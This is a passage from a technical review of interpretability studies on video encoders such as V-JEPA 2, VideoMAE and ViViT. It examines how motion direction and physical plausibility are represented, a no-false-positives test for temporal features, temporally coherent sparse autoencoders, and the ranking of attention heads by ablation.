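where $r$ is its speed and $\theta$ its direction. Joseph and colleagues trained probes for each of these quantities and measured their success as $R^2$, the share of the variation that a probe predicts.

Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers. Direction became reliably readable only in the Physics Emergence Zone. The velocity components $v_x$ and $v_y$, which depend on both speed and direction, also became much easier to read there. The pattern for direction held on CLEVRER, a dataset with several moving objects per video, although the probes explained much less of the variation.

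Before the zone, the encoder already has some information about direction, but its form depends on the location in the frame. In the early layers of V-JEPA 2 Large, a probe that read a single token could not reliably decode the ball's direction, and a probe trained on one half of the frame did not work on the other. Between layers 7 and 8, single tokens became informative about direction and probes began to transfer between halves, as the local signal changed into one with the same form across the frame. Joseph and colleagues compare this with the primate brain, where the visual area V1 registers motion locally and a later area, MT, combines these signals over larger parts of the visual field.

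These results show where motion appears only if the probes detect motion. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, object that a probe may instead detect the ball's positions at different moments. In *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), a probe on an image encoder distinguished leftward from rightward motion with 97.4% accuracy.

### How the encoder represents direction

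Joseph and colleagues then examined individual units in the MLPs of V-JEPA 2. For each unit they fitted the curve

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_c \cos\theta + \beta_s \sin\theta$$

to its activation $y$. The curve peaks at the unit's preferred direction, $\mathrm{atan2}(\beta_s, \beta_c)$, the angle whose cosine and sine are in the ratio $\beta_c$ to $\beta_s$. By the end of the zone, most units responded to direction, and their preferred directions covered the whole circle. The first layer had no such order, and speed showed no similar arrangement at any layer. Neuroscientists call this kind of scheme a population code, because the direction can be read from the pattern across many units and not from any one of them.

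Two dimensions of the residual stream would be enough to store an angle, as its sine and cosine. To see how many V-JEPA 2 uses, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe for direction, deleted the dimensions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and continued until the probes failed. They extracted about 40 to 50 features for direction in the zone and up to 80 near the output. When they used a stricter stopping rule and counted two dimensions for each probe, the total for layers 8 to 19 was between 66 and 136. For the distinction between possible and impossible videos, they extracted about 20 features before the probes failed. These counts measure how many separate ways a linear probe can recover the same information, so they may reflect redundancy more than complexity.

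Because of this redundancy, changing the activations along one probe's dimensions hardly changed the direction that could be read from them. Joseph and colleagues tested larger changes at layer 8 by steering videos with eight directions towards a single target of 90°. They measured the result with a separate probe, trained on videos that were not used to find the steering dimensions. Before steering, its reading was on average 82.9° from the target. This error stayed above 50° when they steered along the dimensions of one to five probes, and fell to 11.9° with those of 20. The main text reports an error of less than 0.5° when all the probes' dimensions are used, but the separate probe is a better test of the steering.

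Even the separate probe measures only what can be read from layer 8. Joseph and colleagues did not test whether steering changes the path that V-JEPA 2's predictor forecasts for the ball.

### Separate subspaces and local attention

Direction and physical plausibility become readable at the same depth, so an encoder might use the one to judge the other. To test this, Joseph and colleagues compared the subspaces spanned by the two sets of probes in V-JEPA 2 Large. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span subspaces $A$ and $B$, the share of $B$ that lies within $A$ is

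$$\frac{\lVert Q_A^{\top} Q_B \rVert_F^2}{\dim B},$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. The direction subspace contained 7 to 13% of the plausibility subspace, and the speed subspace contained about 3% or less. The average angles between subspaces were 69° to 75° for direction and 80° to 83° for speed.

These figures match chance. A random subspace with $k$ of the 1,024 dimensions contains on average $k/1024$ of any other subspace, which for the direction subspace is 6 to 13%. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the encoder does not reuse its representation of direction to judge plausibility. The geometry alone cannot establish this, because an MLP could read the direction of motion, use it to detect an impossible event, and write the result into a different part of the residual stream. The two subspaces would then be nearly orthogonal even though the plausibility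 judgment depended on direction.

Joseph and colleagues also looked for shared mechanisms. In most layers of V-JEPA 2, the attention heads attend over similar distances, but in the zone some heads attend mainly to tokens close by in space and time. The researchers suppressed this local attention in the zone's layers by setting the attention weights for nearby tokens to zero and scaling up the rest. They measured spatial distance $s$ in patches, on a 14 by 14 grid, and temporal distance $t$ in time steps, with eight per clip. The table shows some of their probe results after the ablation.

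| Attention removed | Direction ($R^2$) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 6 time steps | 0.80 | 50.8% | 25.6% |
| Both: 3 patches, 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
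| Both: 13 patches, 6 time steps | below 0 | 50.8% | 11.2% |

The most striking result came from the combined ablation at short range, which almost erased direction and cut accuracy on physics by 17 points but lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. The wider ablations are less selective, and the largest combined one removed two thirds of the accuracy on ImageNet. They are also less local. When attention within three time steps is removed, a token at the fourth step can attend only to the last step. Joseph and colleagues suppressed attention only in the zone, so the experiment does not show that local attention matters more there than in other layers.

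The table also gives better evidence than the angles that the direction and plausibility probes rely on at least partly different information. Removing attention within three time steps left direction mostly readable, but the plausibility probe fell almost to chance. The short-range combined ablation made direction nearly unreadable, but the plausibility probe still scored 61.7%.

### The case against an internal physics engine

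One theory in cognitive science holds that people predict physical events by running a rough simulation in their heads, like the physics engine in a computer game. Such an engine keeps a few variables for each object, such as its position and velocity, and uses them for every task. A rival theory holds that people rely on separate rules of thumb. Joseph and colleagues compare their results with five things one would expect to find if the video encoders contained a physics engine. They conclude that the encoders are closer to the second theory, with distributed representations that differ from task to task.

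V-JEPA 2 spreads the direction of motion over dozens of dimensions, and these overlap with the dimensions for physical plausibility no more than chance would predict. A physics engine would instead use compact variables and share them between tasks. The evidence against compactness is stronger than the evidence against sharing, although the dozens of dimensions could hold redundant copies of one simple variable.

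A physics engine might also derive acceleration from velocity, in which case acceleration should become readable later than velocity. Joseph and colleagues found that both become readable at the same stage. But every ball in the acceleration videos starts at rest, so its average speed is proportional to its acceleration. A probe could therefore predict acceleration from speed alone, so the early result for acceleration may only repeat the one for speed.

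The remaining two expectations concern the format of the motion information. The encoders represent speed and direction separately, rather than horizontal and vertical velocity, but this is evidence only against an engine that uses horizontal and vertical velocity. Direction is also readable from many tokens across the frame, whereas an engine would store it in a slot that belongs to the object. But with only one ball in the video, a model has no need to keep objects apart.

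The results therefore count against a simple, textbook physics engine in these encoders, but leave other forms of simulation possible. Joseph and colleagues did not test collisions or forces, where a simulation would be most useful, and they note that their methods do not identify a full circuit. They also analysed only the encoder. In V-JEPA 2, the predictor forecasts what happens next, so a simulation could be located there.

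## Do video encoders have features for motion, or only for position?

A video encoder could represent a ball rolling left with a feature for leftward motion. It could also have only position features, such as "ball at position 10" in one frame and "ball at position 8" in the next. A probe that uses the whole clip can combine these position features to detect leftward motion, even if no single feature represents motion. Li and colleagues call this the coupling problem, because any movement also changes what the individual frames look like. They call a feature static if one frame is enough to determine its value, and temporal if its value necessarily depends on several frames.

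Probes should succeed under either explanation, so a more accurate probe can't tell us which is right. Li and colleagues therefore designed a test in which any feature that depends only on position scores zero on average, no matter how closely its activation follows the motion in particular clips.

### The no-false-positives test

The test uses synthetic videos of a white ball on a plain grey background. Only the ball's position changes between frames. Each ball follows a set sequence of velocities, and its starting point is drawn uniformly at random, independently of those velocities. The starting area extends beyond each edge of the screen by at least the greatest distance that any ball travels. Some balls therefore enter or leave the screen and others never appear, and all of these videos stay in the dataset.

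At each time step $t$, the test takes the token that contains the centre of the ball and measures how strongly a chosen direction is active there. This activation is $\psi_t$, and it counts as zero while the ball is off-screen. The experimenter also picks a motion variable $\tau_t$, such as speed or horizontal velocity, whose true value is known. For each video with $T$ time steps, the test computes the covariance

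$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\psi_t - \bar\psi)(\tau_t - \bar\tau),$$

where the bars denote averages over the video. $C$ is positive if the activation tends to be high when the motion variable is high. If the average of $C$ over all videos differs significantly from zero, the test flags the direction as temporal.

The proof that static features average zero is short. The deviations $\tau_t - \bar\tau$ add up to zero, so $\bar\psi$ drops out of the formula:

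$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \psi_t\,(\tau_t - \bar\tau).$$

Now take all videos that share one sequence of velocities. By time $t$, every ball has moved by the same amount, which shifts the whole area of possible positions. Because the margin is wide enough, the shifted area still covers the screen, and each visible position is as likely at one time step as at any other. The activation of a static feature depends only on that position, so its average over starting points is the same number $\mu$ at every step. The average covariance is then

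$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \frac{\mu}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\tau_t - \bar\tau) = 0.$$

This holds for every sequence of velocities and therefore for any mixture of them.

A small example, adapted from Li and colleagues, shows the cancellation. The screen is a line from 0 to 3, and a clip has two time steps. The ball's velocity is 0 at the first step and 2 at the second, so a ball that starts at 1 is at 1 and then at 3. Since the ball travels 2 units, starting points must range from −2 to 5. With these velocities, $C$ is half the difference between the second activation and the first. The static feature in the table has an activation of 2 when the ball is between 0 and 1, an activation of 1 when it is between 2 and 3, and 0 elsewhere. The motion feature's activation equals the ball's velocity whenever the ball is visible.

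| Starting point | Static feature (step 1, step 2) | $C$ | Motion feature (step 1, step 2) | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 0, 2 | +1 | 0, 2 | +1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 2 | +1 |
| 0 to 1 | 2, 1 | −½ | 0, 2 | +1 |
| 1 to 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1, 0 | −½ | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Over the full range, the static feature averages 0 and the motion feature averages 3/7, or about 0.43. If every ball had started on the screen, the first two rows would be missing. The static feature would then average −1/3 and look like a feature for slow movement. The test uses covariance instead of correlation because correlation divides each covariance by the spread of the activation in that clip. This would turn +1, −½ and −½ into +1, −1 and −1, which no longer sum to 0.

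The theorem is about the average over unlimited videos, so a finite sample can still produce a false positive. To make this unlikely, Li and colleagues divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of directions tested.

### Results for three video encoders

Li and colleagues rendered 3,000 ball videos of 16 frames each and tested five variables: speed, horizontal velocity, vertical velocity, the size of the acceleration, and direction. They chose the velocity sequences so that these variables hardly covaried. In the final layer of each model, they tested the individual coordinates of the residual stream, called axes, and the features of an SAE trained on clips from Something-Something v2. Most SAE features never became active on the ball videos, so they could not be tested.

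| Model | Axes flagged | SAE features evaluated | SAE features flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE | 540 of 768 | 571 of 6,144 | 172 |
| VideoMAE, trained further to name actions | 707 of 768 | 637 of 6,144 | 109 |
| V-JEPA 2 Large | 294 of 1,024 | 2,783 of 8,192 | 62 |
| TimeSformer | 426 of 768 | 93 of 6,144 | 13 |
| DINOv2 | 0 of 768 | 597 of 6,144 | 0 |

DINOv2 is the control. It processes each frame separately, so none of its features can depend on other frames. The test flagged no directions in DINOv2 but flagged some in every video encoder.

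An axis mixes many properties, and the test flags it if it carries even a trace of motion, so the high counts for axes do not mean that most of the representation concerns motion. Li and colleagues showed this with artificial activation vectors, in which they knew which directions carried motion, position, fixed content or noise. The test flagged none of the 200 directions without motion and all 20 directions in which motion made up 0.004% of the squared length. They also trained an SAE on these vectors, and the test flagged 8 of its features. On average, 58% of the squared length of the flagged features lay in the motion directions, compared with 0.3% for the others.

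The artificial data are a weaker check on the theorem itself because Li and colleagues gave the position signals a random sign in every video, so the signals did not need off-screen starting points to cancel. Only the experiment on DINOv2 tests whether these starting points remove the effect of position in a real network.

### What a flag leaves open

A feature flagged for a motion variable may not encode that variable. In all the video models except the VideoMAE trained on action labels, far more axes were flagged for acceleration than for any other variable, but those axes may encode something else that varies with acceleration. Li and colleagues demonstrated this risk with a second set of videos in which speed and acceleration rose and fell together. On these videos, the number of V-JEPA 2's SAE features flagged for speed rose from 4 to 64, although the encoder and the SAE were unchanged.

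Better videos cannot fully solve this. Suppose an encoder represents velocity $v$ along a direction $d_v$ and acceleration $a$ along $d_a$. For any number $\alpha$,

$$v\,d_v + a\,d_a = v\,(d_v + \alpha d_a) + (a - \alpha v)\,d_a .$$

The right-hand side describes the same activations with a different "velocity direction" and a different second variable. We cannot tell from the activations which description is correct. Li and colleagues also prove that no set of velocity sequences makes velocity uncorrelated with every other motion variable that could in principle be separated from it.

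A flagged feature may track the frame number rather than motion. A static feature's activation is defined as one that may depend on the ball's position but not on the frame number. A feature that grew stronger towards the end of every clip would therefore count as temporal, and the test would flag it for any variable that tends to rise or fall over time. The DINOv2 control cannot rule this out because DINOv2 receives no frame number. VideoMAE and TimeSformer add a vector to each token for its place in the clip. V-JEPA 2 uses rotary position embeddings, which affect only how queries match keys, so this is less of a problem there. Adding frame numbers to DINOv2's tokens would give a stricter control.

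A flag also doesn't show that attention compared the frames. In VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2, the flag may reflect only the ball's shift within a two-frame tubelet.

An unflagged feature isn't necessarily static. It might respond to a hand moving left or to growing brightness, neither of which occurs in the ball videos. It might also be related to motion in a way that covariance doesn't detect. For example, a direction-tuned unit in V-JEPA 2 that prefers 0° would respond equally at +60° and −60°, so its covariance with the angle could be zero. The test flagged no axis for direction in V-JEPA 2's final layer, but this is weak evidence that the layer lacks direction features.

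### Erasing the flagged features

If encoders rely on these features to recognize actions, removing them should reduce accuracy more than removing others. Li and colleagues erased the directions of the flagged SAE features from every token and measured accuracy on 1,740 clips from the 174 classes of Something-Something v2. For comparison, they erased the same number of features with the weakest measured relation to motion, and the same number of random unflagged features. In TimeSformer, they used the second-to-last layer, where they had flagged 16 features, because the final layer's patch tokens do not affect the classification.

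| Model | Nothing erased | Flagged | Least related to motion | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, trained to name actions | 62.9% | 57.2% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 68.1% | 57.8% | 54.0% | 56.2% |
| TimeSformer | 49.5% | 46.0% | 45.5% | 49.0% |

Only VideoMAE shows the expected pattern. In V-JEPA 2, erasing the flagged features did less damage than either comparison.

An easier test for motion features is choosing between two opposite actions, such as pushing something left to right or right to left. Over 35 such pairs, erasing the flagged features lowered accuracy by 2.1 points in VideoMAE (compared with 0.9 for random features), 1.7 in V-JEPA 2 (compared with 2.2) and 1.1 in TimeSformer (compared with 0.1).

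Li and colleagues also forced single features to a very high or very low activation and counted the cases in which at least half of a pair's videos switched to the opposite action. VideoMAE had six such cases among the flagged features and none among the features least related to motion. V-JEPA 2 had five and four, and TimeSformer had three and four.

Li and colleagues suggest that the part of the model that names the action can itself compute motion by combining static features from different frames. This is plausible, because in earlier work they cite, DINOv2 features gave respectable results on Something-Something v2. But the experiment does not rule out simpler explanations. The ball videos may have missed the motion features that matter for hands and household objects, and only 62 of the more than 8,000 features active in V-JEPA 2 on natural video were erased. The SAEs are also imperfect,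 and V-JEPA 2's explains only about two thirds of the variation in the activations.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on video

The quality of the SAE matters here because an ordinary SAE treats every token of a video as a separate example, even when tokens come from consecutive frames. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) examined how this affects the features, using TopK SAEs that keep the 64 strongest of 6,144 features for each token and set the rest to zero. A slight change in a patch between frames can push a feature out of the top 64, so a feature for a pushing hand may be active in frame 3, inactive in frame 4 and active again in frame 6.

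They measured this flicker by correlating a feature's activation in one frame with its activation in the next. The average correlation was 0.435 for DINOv2's original activations and 0.277 for the SAE's features. Li and colleagues avoided TopK SAEs for this reason and instead used a penalty that favours small activations.

Dokme and Vishwanath's remedy was to add a term to the training loss:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_{t,i},\, z_{t+1,i})/\eta\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_{t,i},\, z_{t+1,j})/\eta\big)} .$$

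Here $z_{t,i}$ lists the feature strengths for patch $i$ in frame $t$, "sim" is the cosine similarity and $\eta$ is a constant. The term is small when a patch has similar features in successive frames and different features from other patches. In some versions they also required the first 20% of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself, so that these features would capture the main content and the rest would capture fine detail.

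The more coherent SAEs reconstructed DINOv2's activations less accurately. The ordinary SAE explained 45% of the variation in the activations. The version with the new term explained 32%, and its frame-to-frame correlation rose only to 0.299. With both changes and stronger pressure towards coherence, the correlation reached 0.462, above that of the original activations, but the SAE explained just 28% of the variation.

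A probe identified actions with 17.4% accuracy from the original activations, 19.1% from the ordinary SAE's features, and 20.2% from the features of the SAE with the new term. Averaging the ordinary SAE's features over time lowered accuracy to 7.1%. With the new term, the probe depended heavily on a few features. Setting the ten it weighted most heavily to zero lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while removing ten random features had no such effect. Dokme and Vishwanath changed only the probe's input, so this result doesn't show whether the encoder itself uses those features.

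The remedy made little difference to VideoMAE, perhaps because its training on video already gives it coherent features. VideoMAE did benefit from an ordinary SAE. When Dokme and Vishwanath searched for videos that matched a written action, the correct result came first 25.6% of the time with SAE features and 13.4% with the original activations. Much of this gain may come from the SAE's representation being eight times larger, since the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, which are the original size, reached only 15.2%.

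Coherence is not evidence of motion features. The flicker measurements come from DINOv2, which cannot represent motion within a token. The new term also compares the same place in successive frames, so it favours keeping the same features even after a ball has rolled out of a patch. It therefore suits stationary objects and scenery better than brief events. Finding motion features would still require applying a test like that of Li and colleagues to the more coherent SAEs.

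### How much of the objection remains

The probes that Joseph and colleagues used to read direction from V-JEPA 2 could have used position as a shortcut. The balls in their videos start within 2 metres of the centre of an 8-metre floor in each dimension, and the fastest rolls about 4.7 metres during a clip, which lasts two thirds of a second. A ball that spends most of its clip on the left was therefore probably rolling left. Training the same probes on videos with the wider range of starting points would remove this shortcut.

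The no-false-positives test's results across layers fit the earlier account, although the test does not show which features those probes used. In V-JEPA 2 Large, it flagged 40 axes for horizontal velocity at layer 5 (before the Physics Emergence Zone), 277 at layer 11 and 2 at the final layer. For speed, it flagged 214, 327 and 45. Speed thus appears earlier than velocity, and both are most widespread in the middle of the network, but a flag cannot confirm that an axis encodes the variable.

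Joseph and colleagues' ablation experiment is stronger evidence for a motion feature than their probe experiment. Their probes transferred between halves of the frame, which fits a true motion feature but would also occur if attention had copied a record of the ball's positions to every token. Ablating short-range attention almost erased direction, which is harder to explain by position alone. This suggests that the encoder computes direction by comparing neighbouring places at successive moments.

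*V-JEPA-LM* tests encoders on 1,200 natural video clips and their reversed copies. In an encoder that processes frames separately, reversal only changes the order of the tokens. A probe given this order could still tell forward from backward clips with 65.3% accuracy using SigLIP, an image encoder trained on captions, compared with 80.8% using V-JEPA 2.1. In V-JEPA 2.1, reversal also changed the content of the tokens, partly along a direction shared by different clips. ViCLIP, a video encoder trained to match clips with text, had no such shared direction although it attends across frames, and neither did VideoMAE.

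Position alone therefore probably doesn't explain everything that probes decode from V-JEPA models. No one has yet measured how much of the probes' accuracy on direction comes from motion features and how much comes from position.

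## Which attention heads and MLPs do the work in video encoders?

Direction becomes readable at layer 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large, but this does not show which of the 16 attention heads and the MLP in each layer compute it. Joseph and colleagues showed that suppressing short-range attention damages the readout of direction and physical plausibility, and that many MLP units respond to direction, but they did not measure how much individual heads or MLPs contribute. Two other studies compare the effects of components, one by following a single pair of videos through ViViT and the other by ranking every head in four encoders.

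### A strike and a gutter ball in ViViT

Chereddy used the base version of ViViT, which has 12 blocks with 12 attention heads each, and two ten-second bowling clips from Kinetics-400, one ending in a strike and the other in the gutter. The dataset labels both clips "bowling", and ViViT classifies both correctly. Chereddy asked whether the network still represents the outcome, and which components produce that representation.

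To locate it, Chereddy subtracted the activations for the gutter ball from those for the strike at each layer and measured the length of the result:

$$\lVert \Delta_\ell \rVert = \lVert a_\ell^{\text{strike}} - a_\ell^{\text{gutter}} \rVert_2 .$$

The average length rose from about 75 at layer 5 to more than 250 at layer 11, the last layer. Chereddy concludes that the network gradually builds a representation of success or failure over these layers.

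This measure includes everything that differs between the clips, such as the bowler or the lighting. The probe that scored 100% from the first layer had the same weakness, and Chereddy calls its result misleading. Chereddy argues that the difference measure is more trustworthy because it rises late, but the rise may have a simpler cause. As *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains, the residual stream tends to get longer with depth because each layer adds to it. If the activations for both clips triple in length and the angle between them stays the same, their difference triples too. Dividing by the length of the activations would show whether the difference grows faster than the activations do. Comparing two different strikes would show how large the difference is when the outcome is the same.

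Chereddy then copied the output of one attention layer or one MLP at a time from the strike run into the gutter run. If $\Delta_{\text{patch}}$ is the resulting change at layer 11, the recovery is

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{patch}} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_{11} \rVert}\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\Delta_{\text{patch}} \cdot \Delta_{11}) \times 100\% .$$

| Layer | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.4% | 60.2% |
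| 5 | 50.2% | 57.5% |
| 6 | 43.6% | 49.1% |
| 7 | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| 8 | 37.7% | 42.1% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 58.7% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 43.4% |

The MLPs score higher than attention in every layer from 4 to 9, so Chereddy describes attention as gathering evidence and the MLPs as composing it into the concept of success.

Most of the margins are small, and the formula makes them hard to interpret because the direction of a patch's effect changes only the sign of the recovery. Suppose activations have two dimensions, the strike differs from the gutter ball by (10, 0), and a patch moves the activations by (1, 5). The patch moves them only a tenth of the way towards the strike, but the formula gives a recovery of 51%.

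The percentages also overlap, since the 14 values add up to 672%. One reason is that an output copied from the strike run already reflects the strike versions of all earlier components, which Heimersheim and Nanda note is true of patching in general. Each MLP receives the output of the attention layer in its own block, so copying the MLP's output also copies some of that attention layer's effect. An MLP could therefore score higher than attention even if it added little of its own.

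In another test, Chereddy set to zero the 10% of tokens (313) that contributed most to the "bowling" logit. The logit fell only from 17.00 to 16.66 for the strike and from 16.52 to 16.50 for the gutter ball, and the next label, "throwing ball", stayed below 10 in both cases. Chereddy infers that the outcome circuit operates independently of the classification. The result shows that the label does not depend on those tokens alone, as the other 90% may contain plenty of evidence of bowling. But Chereddy does not report how the ablation changed the difference between strike and gutter ball, so the test cannot show that the circuit is independent of the classification. Chereddy also acknowledges that, with only one pair of videos, the components might be responding to something like background texture.

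### Ranking 384 heads

Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, tested many more videos and models. They studied the large versions of V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE and VideoMAE V2, each with 24 blocks of 16 heads. They used four tasks with 900 or 1,000 videos each:

- Action: ten kinds of action from Something-Something v2, such as folding and pouring.
- Object: nine activities with musical instruments from another dataset, UCF101.
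- Direction: whether someone pushes or pulls an object to the left or to the right.
- Outcome: whether an action succeeds, or the person fails or only pretends.

These encoders do not output labels, so Yang and colleagues trained a new linear probe on the final layer after every ablation. Their results show how much task information a linear probe can still recover from that layer when certain heads are removed.

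Like Kowal and colleagues with concepts, Yang and colleagues removed many heads at once, because other heads can make up for a single missing one. In each of 3,000 trials per model they picked a random quarter of the heads (96 of 384) and replaced each head's output with its average. The importance of head $h$ is

$$I(h) = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{n=1}^{3000} \mathbf{1}[h \in S_n]\, D(S_n),$$

where $S_n$ is the set removed in trial $n$, $D(S_n)$ is the resulting drop in accuracy, and $N_h$ is the number of trials that removed $h$, about 750. Each of those trials also removed 95 other heads. Since these were chosen at random, they add roughly the same amount to every head's score and have little effect on the ranking.

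The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when Yang and colleagues removed the quarter of heads that ranked highest or lowest on Action.

| Model | Heads removed | Action | Object | Direction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Top quarter | −34.3 | −30.6 | −31.1 | −19.3 |
| | Bottom quarter | +3.9 | +0.8 | +1.8 | +2.5 |
| VideoMAE | Top quarter | −25.7 | −51.6 | −10.0 | −11.8 |
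| | Bottom quarter | +6.1 | −5.2 | +2.5 | +2.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Top quarter | −27.9 | −26.6 | −20.7 | −16.1 |
| | Bottom quarter | +12.9 | 0.0 | +3.2 | +2.5 |
| VideoMAE V2 | Top quarter | −23.9 | −11.1 | −8.9 | −6.1 |
| | Bottom quarter | +8.6 | 0.0 | +8.9 | +3.2 |

The heads that matter for recognizing actions also matter for the other tasks. The Object task is the best test of this because its videos come from a different dataset. When Yang and colleagues ranked the heads again using Object, the top quarters of the action and Object rankings shared 57 heads in V-JEPA, 51 in V-JEPA 2, 46 in VideoMAE and 34 in VideoMAE V2, compared with 24 expected by chance.

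One explanation is that these heads keep the representations of different videos apart. When Yang and colleagues kept only the less important half of V-JEPA's heads, representations of different videos became much more alike in deeper layers, while keeping only the more important half largely preserved the distances between them. Any probe would benefit from heads that keep videos distinguishable, so a high rank does not show that a head computes motion or recognizes objects.

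The gains from removing the lowest-ranked heads are less certain. Yang and colleagues appear to have used the same test videos to rank the heads on Action and to measure the gains, which would exaggerate them. On Object, removing these heads brought almost no gain. An earlier result suggests, though, that some heads reduce accuracy on narrow tasks. Kowal and colleagues ranked the heads of a VideoMAE action classifier on training videos and removed the least important third, which raised its accuracy on separate videos of six kinds of spill from 37.1% to 41.4%.

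### How MLPs change the importance of heads

In V-JEPA, the size of a head's immediate effect barely predicts its importance. Yang and colleagues removed each head in turn and measured how much the tokens changed, first after the attention layer and then after the MLP in the same block. The change after the attention layer had a correlation of only −0.05 with the head's importance rank, and the change after the MLP had a correlation of −0.21. Rank 1 is the most important head, so a negative correlation means that more important heads tend to cause larger changes. The correlation after the MLP is still weak, but it suggests that a head's importance depends partly on how the MLP responds to its output.

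Yang and colleagues also ran two experiments on the MLPs. In the first, they set the MLP's output to zero in six blocks and ranked each block's heads again. Some heads moved far up or down the ranking. In the second, they kept only the less important half of all heads and retrained the MLPs for one pass through Something-Something v2, using V-JEPA's original training task. This partly restored accuracy on Action and Object, although the heads had not changed. The remaining heads must therefore have supplied useful information that the original MLPs did not make easy to read. However, retraining shows what MLPs can learn to do with those heads, which may differ from what they do in the original network.

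### Short-range heads matter more as a group

For each head, Yang and colleagues also measured the average distance between a token and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention:

$$d_s = \Big\langle \sum_j A_{ij}\, \lVert p_j - p_i \rVert \Big\rangle ,$$

where $p_i$ is the position of token $i$ in the frame and the angle brackets denote an average over tokens and videos. In all four models, heads with a shorter spatial range tended to be more important. But the relationship is loose, and in V-JEPA many short-range heads rank low.

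Removing short-range heads together nevertheless did more damage than removing the highest-ranked heads. In V-JEPA, removing the quarter of heads with the shortest spatial range lowered accuracy on Action by 43.6 points, compared with 34.3 for the quarter ranked most important. Removing the short-range set also did more damage on Action in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2, while in VideoMAE the two sets did about equal damage.

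Redundancy could explain why heads with low scores matter so much together. Suppose that four short-range heads do the same job and any one of them is enough. Only about 1.5% of the trials that remove one of them also remove the other three, so none of the four will seem important. Removing all short-range heads leaves no substitute to do the job.

Yang and colleagues emphasize another reason: short links add up across layers. If heads read from two patches away, a signal can travel from the centre of the frame to an edge seven patches away in four blocks. To test this, they slightly changed the central token at V-JEPA's input and measured how strongly the tokens along the border of the frame responded, first with only the shorter-range half of the heads and then with only the longer-range half. The border responded more strongly with the long-range heads in the early layers, as expected,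 but more strongly with the short-range heads in the later layers. A strong response shows that a disturbance spreads, but not that it carries useful information.

The results fit together if signals can take many alternative routes made of short steps. Adding up across layers would not by itself explain the low individual scores, because if a signal had to pass through every head in a chain, removing any one would block it, and each head would score highly.

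### What fixed attention can replace

A short-range head's attention pattern might depend on the content of the video, or the head might always blend the same neighbouring positions, as a convolutional network does. To find out, Yang and colleagues replaced the attention weights of V-JEPA's heads with fixed ones. They averaged each head's weights over many videos and then over all pairs of tokens with the same displacement in space and time. The resulting kernel might, for example, always give a weight of 0.1 to the patch on the left at the previous time step. The kernel replaces the head's QK part, while the OV part still copies content from the current video.

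Fixed kernels recovered 56% of the accuracy lost on Action for the quarter of heads with the shortest spatial range, 75% for the quarter with the shortest temporal range, and only 27% for the quarter ranked most important. The remaining loss was about 19 percentage points for the spatially short-range heads and 25 for the most important heads. Removing the output of the spatially short-range heads entirely therefore lowers accuracy more than removing that of the most important heads, but the most important heads depend more on attention patterns that change with each video.

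### Comparing the two accounts

"Attention gathers, MLPs compose" is partly true of every transformer, because only attention moves information between tokens. *How Do DiTs Denoise?* (2026) describes a similar division in image generators. Chereddy makes the stronger claim that MLPs are the main source of the outcome representation, but the recovery percentages do not establish this. Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that it may be a mistake to credit attention and MLPs separately, since a head's importance depends on the MLP that follows it.

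Much of what short-range heads contribute comes from fixed kernels, which mix nearby tokens in the same way for every video. This mixing does not require the heads to select evidence relevant to the task.

Yang and colleagues provide better evidence for Chereddy's more general suggestion that video encoders represent whether an action succeeds. Chance accuracy on Outcome is 50%, so V-JEPA's loss of 19.3 points implies that a probe could predict the outcome from the intact encoder well above chance. But V-JEPA was trained without labels, so this does not show whether a model trained only to name actions also represents outcomes that its labels don't cover.

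### What a full circuit would need

Neither study identifies a circuit like the one Żukowska and colleagues found for recognizing objects in ViT-Base. Finding one would first require a behaviour that appears in the output, and ViViT classifies both bowling clips the same way. An encoder trained on Something-Something v2 has separate labels for picking something up and pretending to pick it up. Patching experiments could use the difference between those two logits as a clear target.

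The experiment would also need many pairs of videos that differ only in the outcome. Inpainting, which Żukowska and colleagues used for images, is harder for video because an edited video must stay consistent from frame to frame. Rendered scenes would make these pairs easier to create.

The search would then have to test connections as well as components. ViT-Base has roughly 2,000 candidate connections. By the same count, an encoder with 24 blocks of 16 heads has about 10,000, and each test has to process whole clips. Path patching could settle whether a head affects the answer through a later component, or affects it directly while the later component only strengthens or weakens the signal. Yang and colleagues leave this question open. Heimersheim and Nanda describe both cases, which ordinary patching cannot tell apart.

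Ranking single heads in a video encoder would not reveal how pairs of heads interact, so pairs need to be studied too. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) examined them in an image classifier, ViT-B/16. Paths through two heads had little net effect on the class score because positive and negative contributions of similar size cancelled out.

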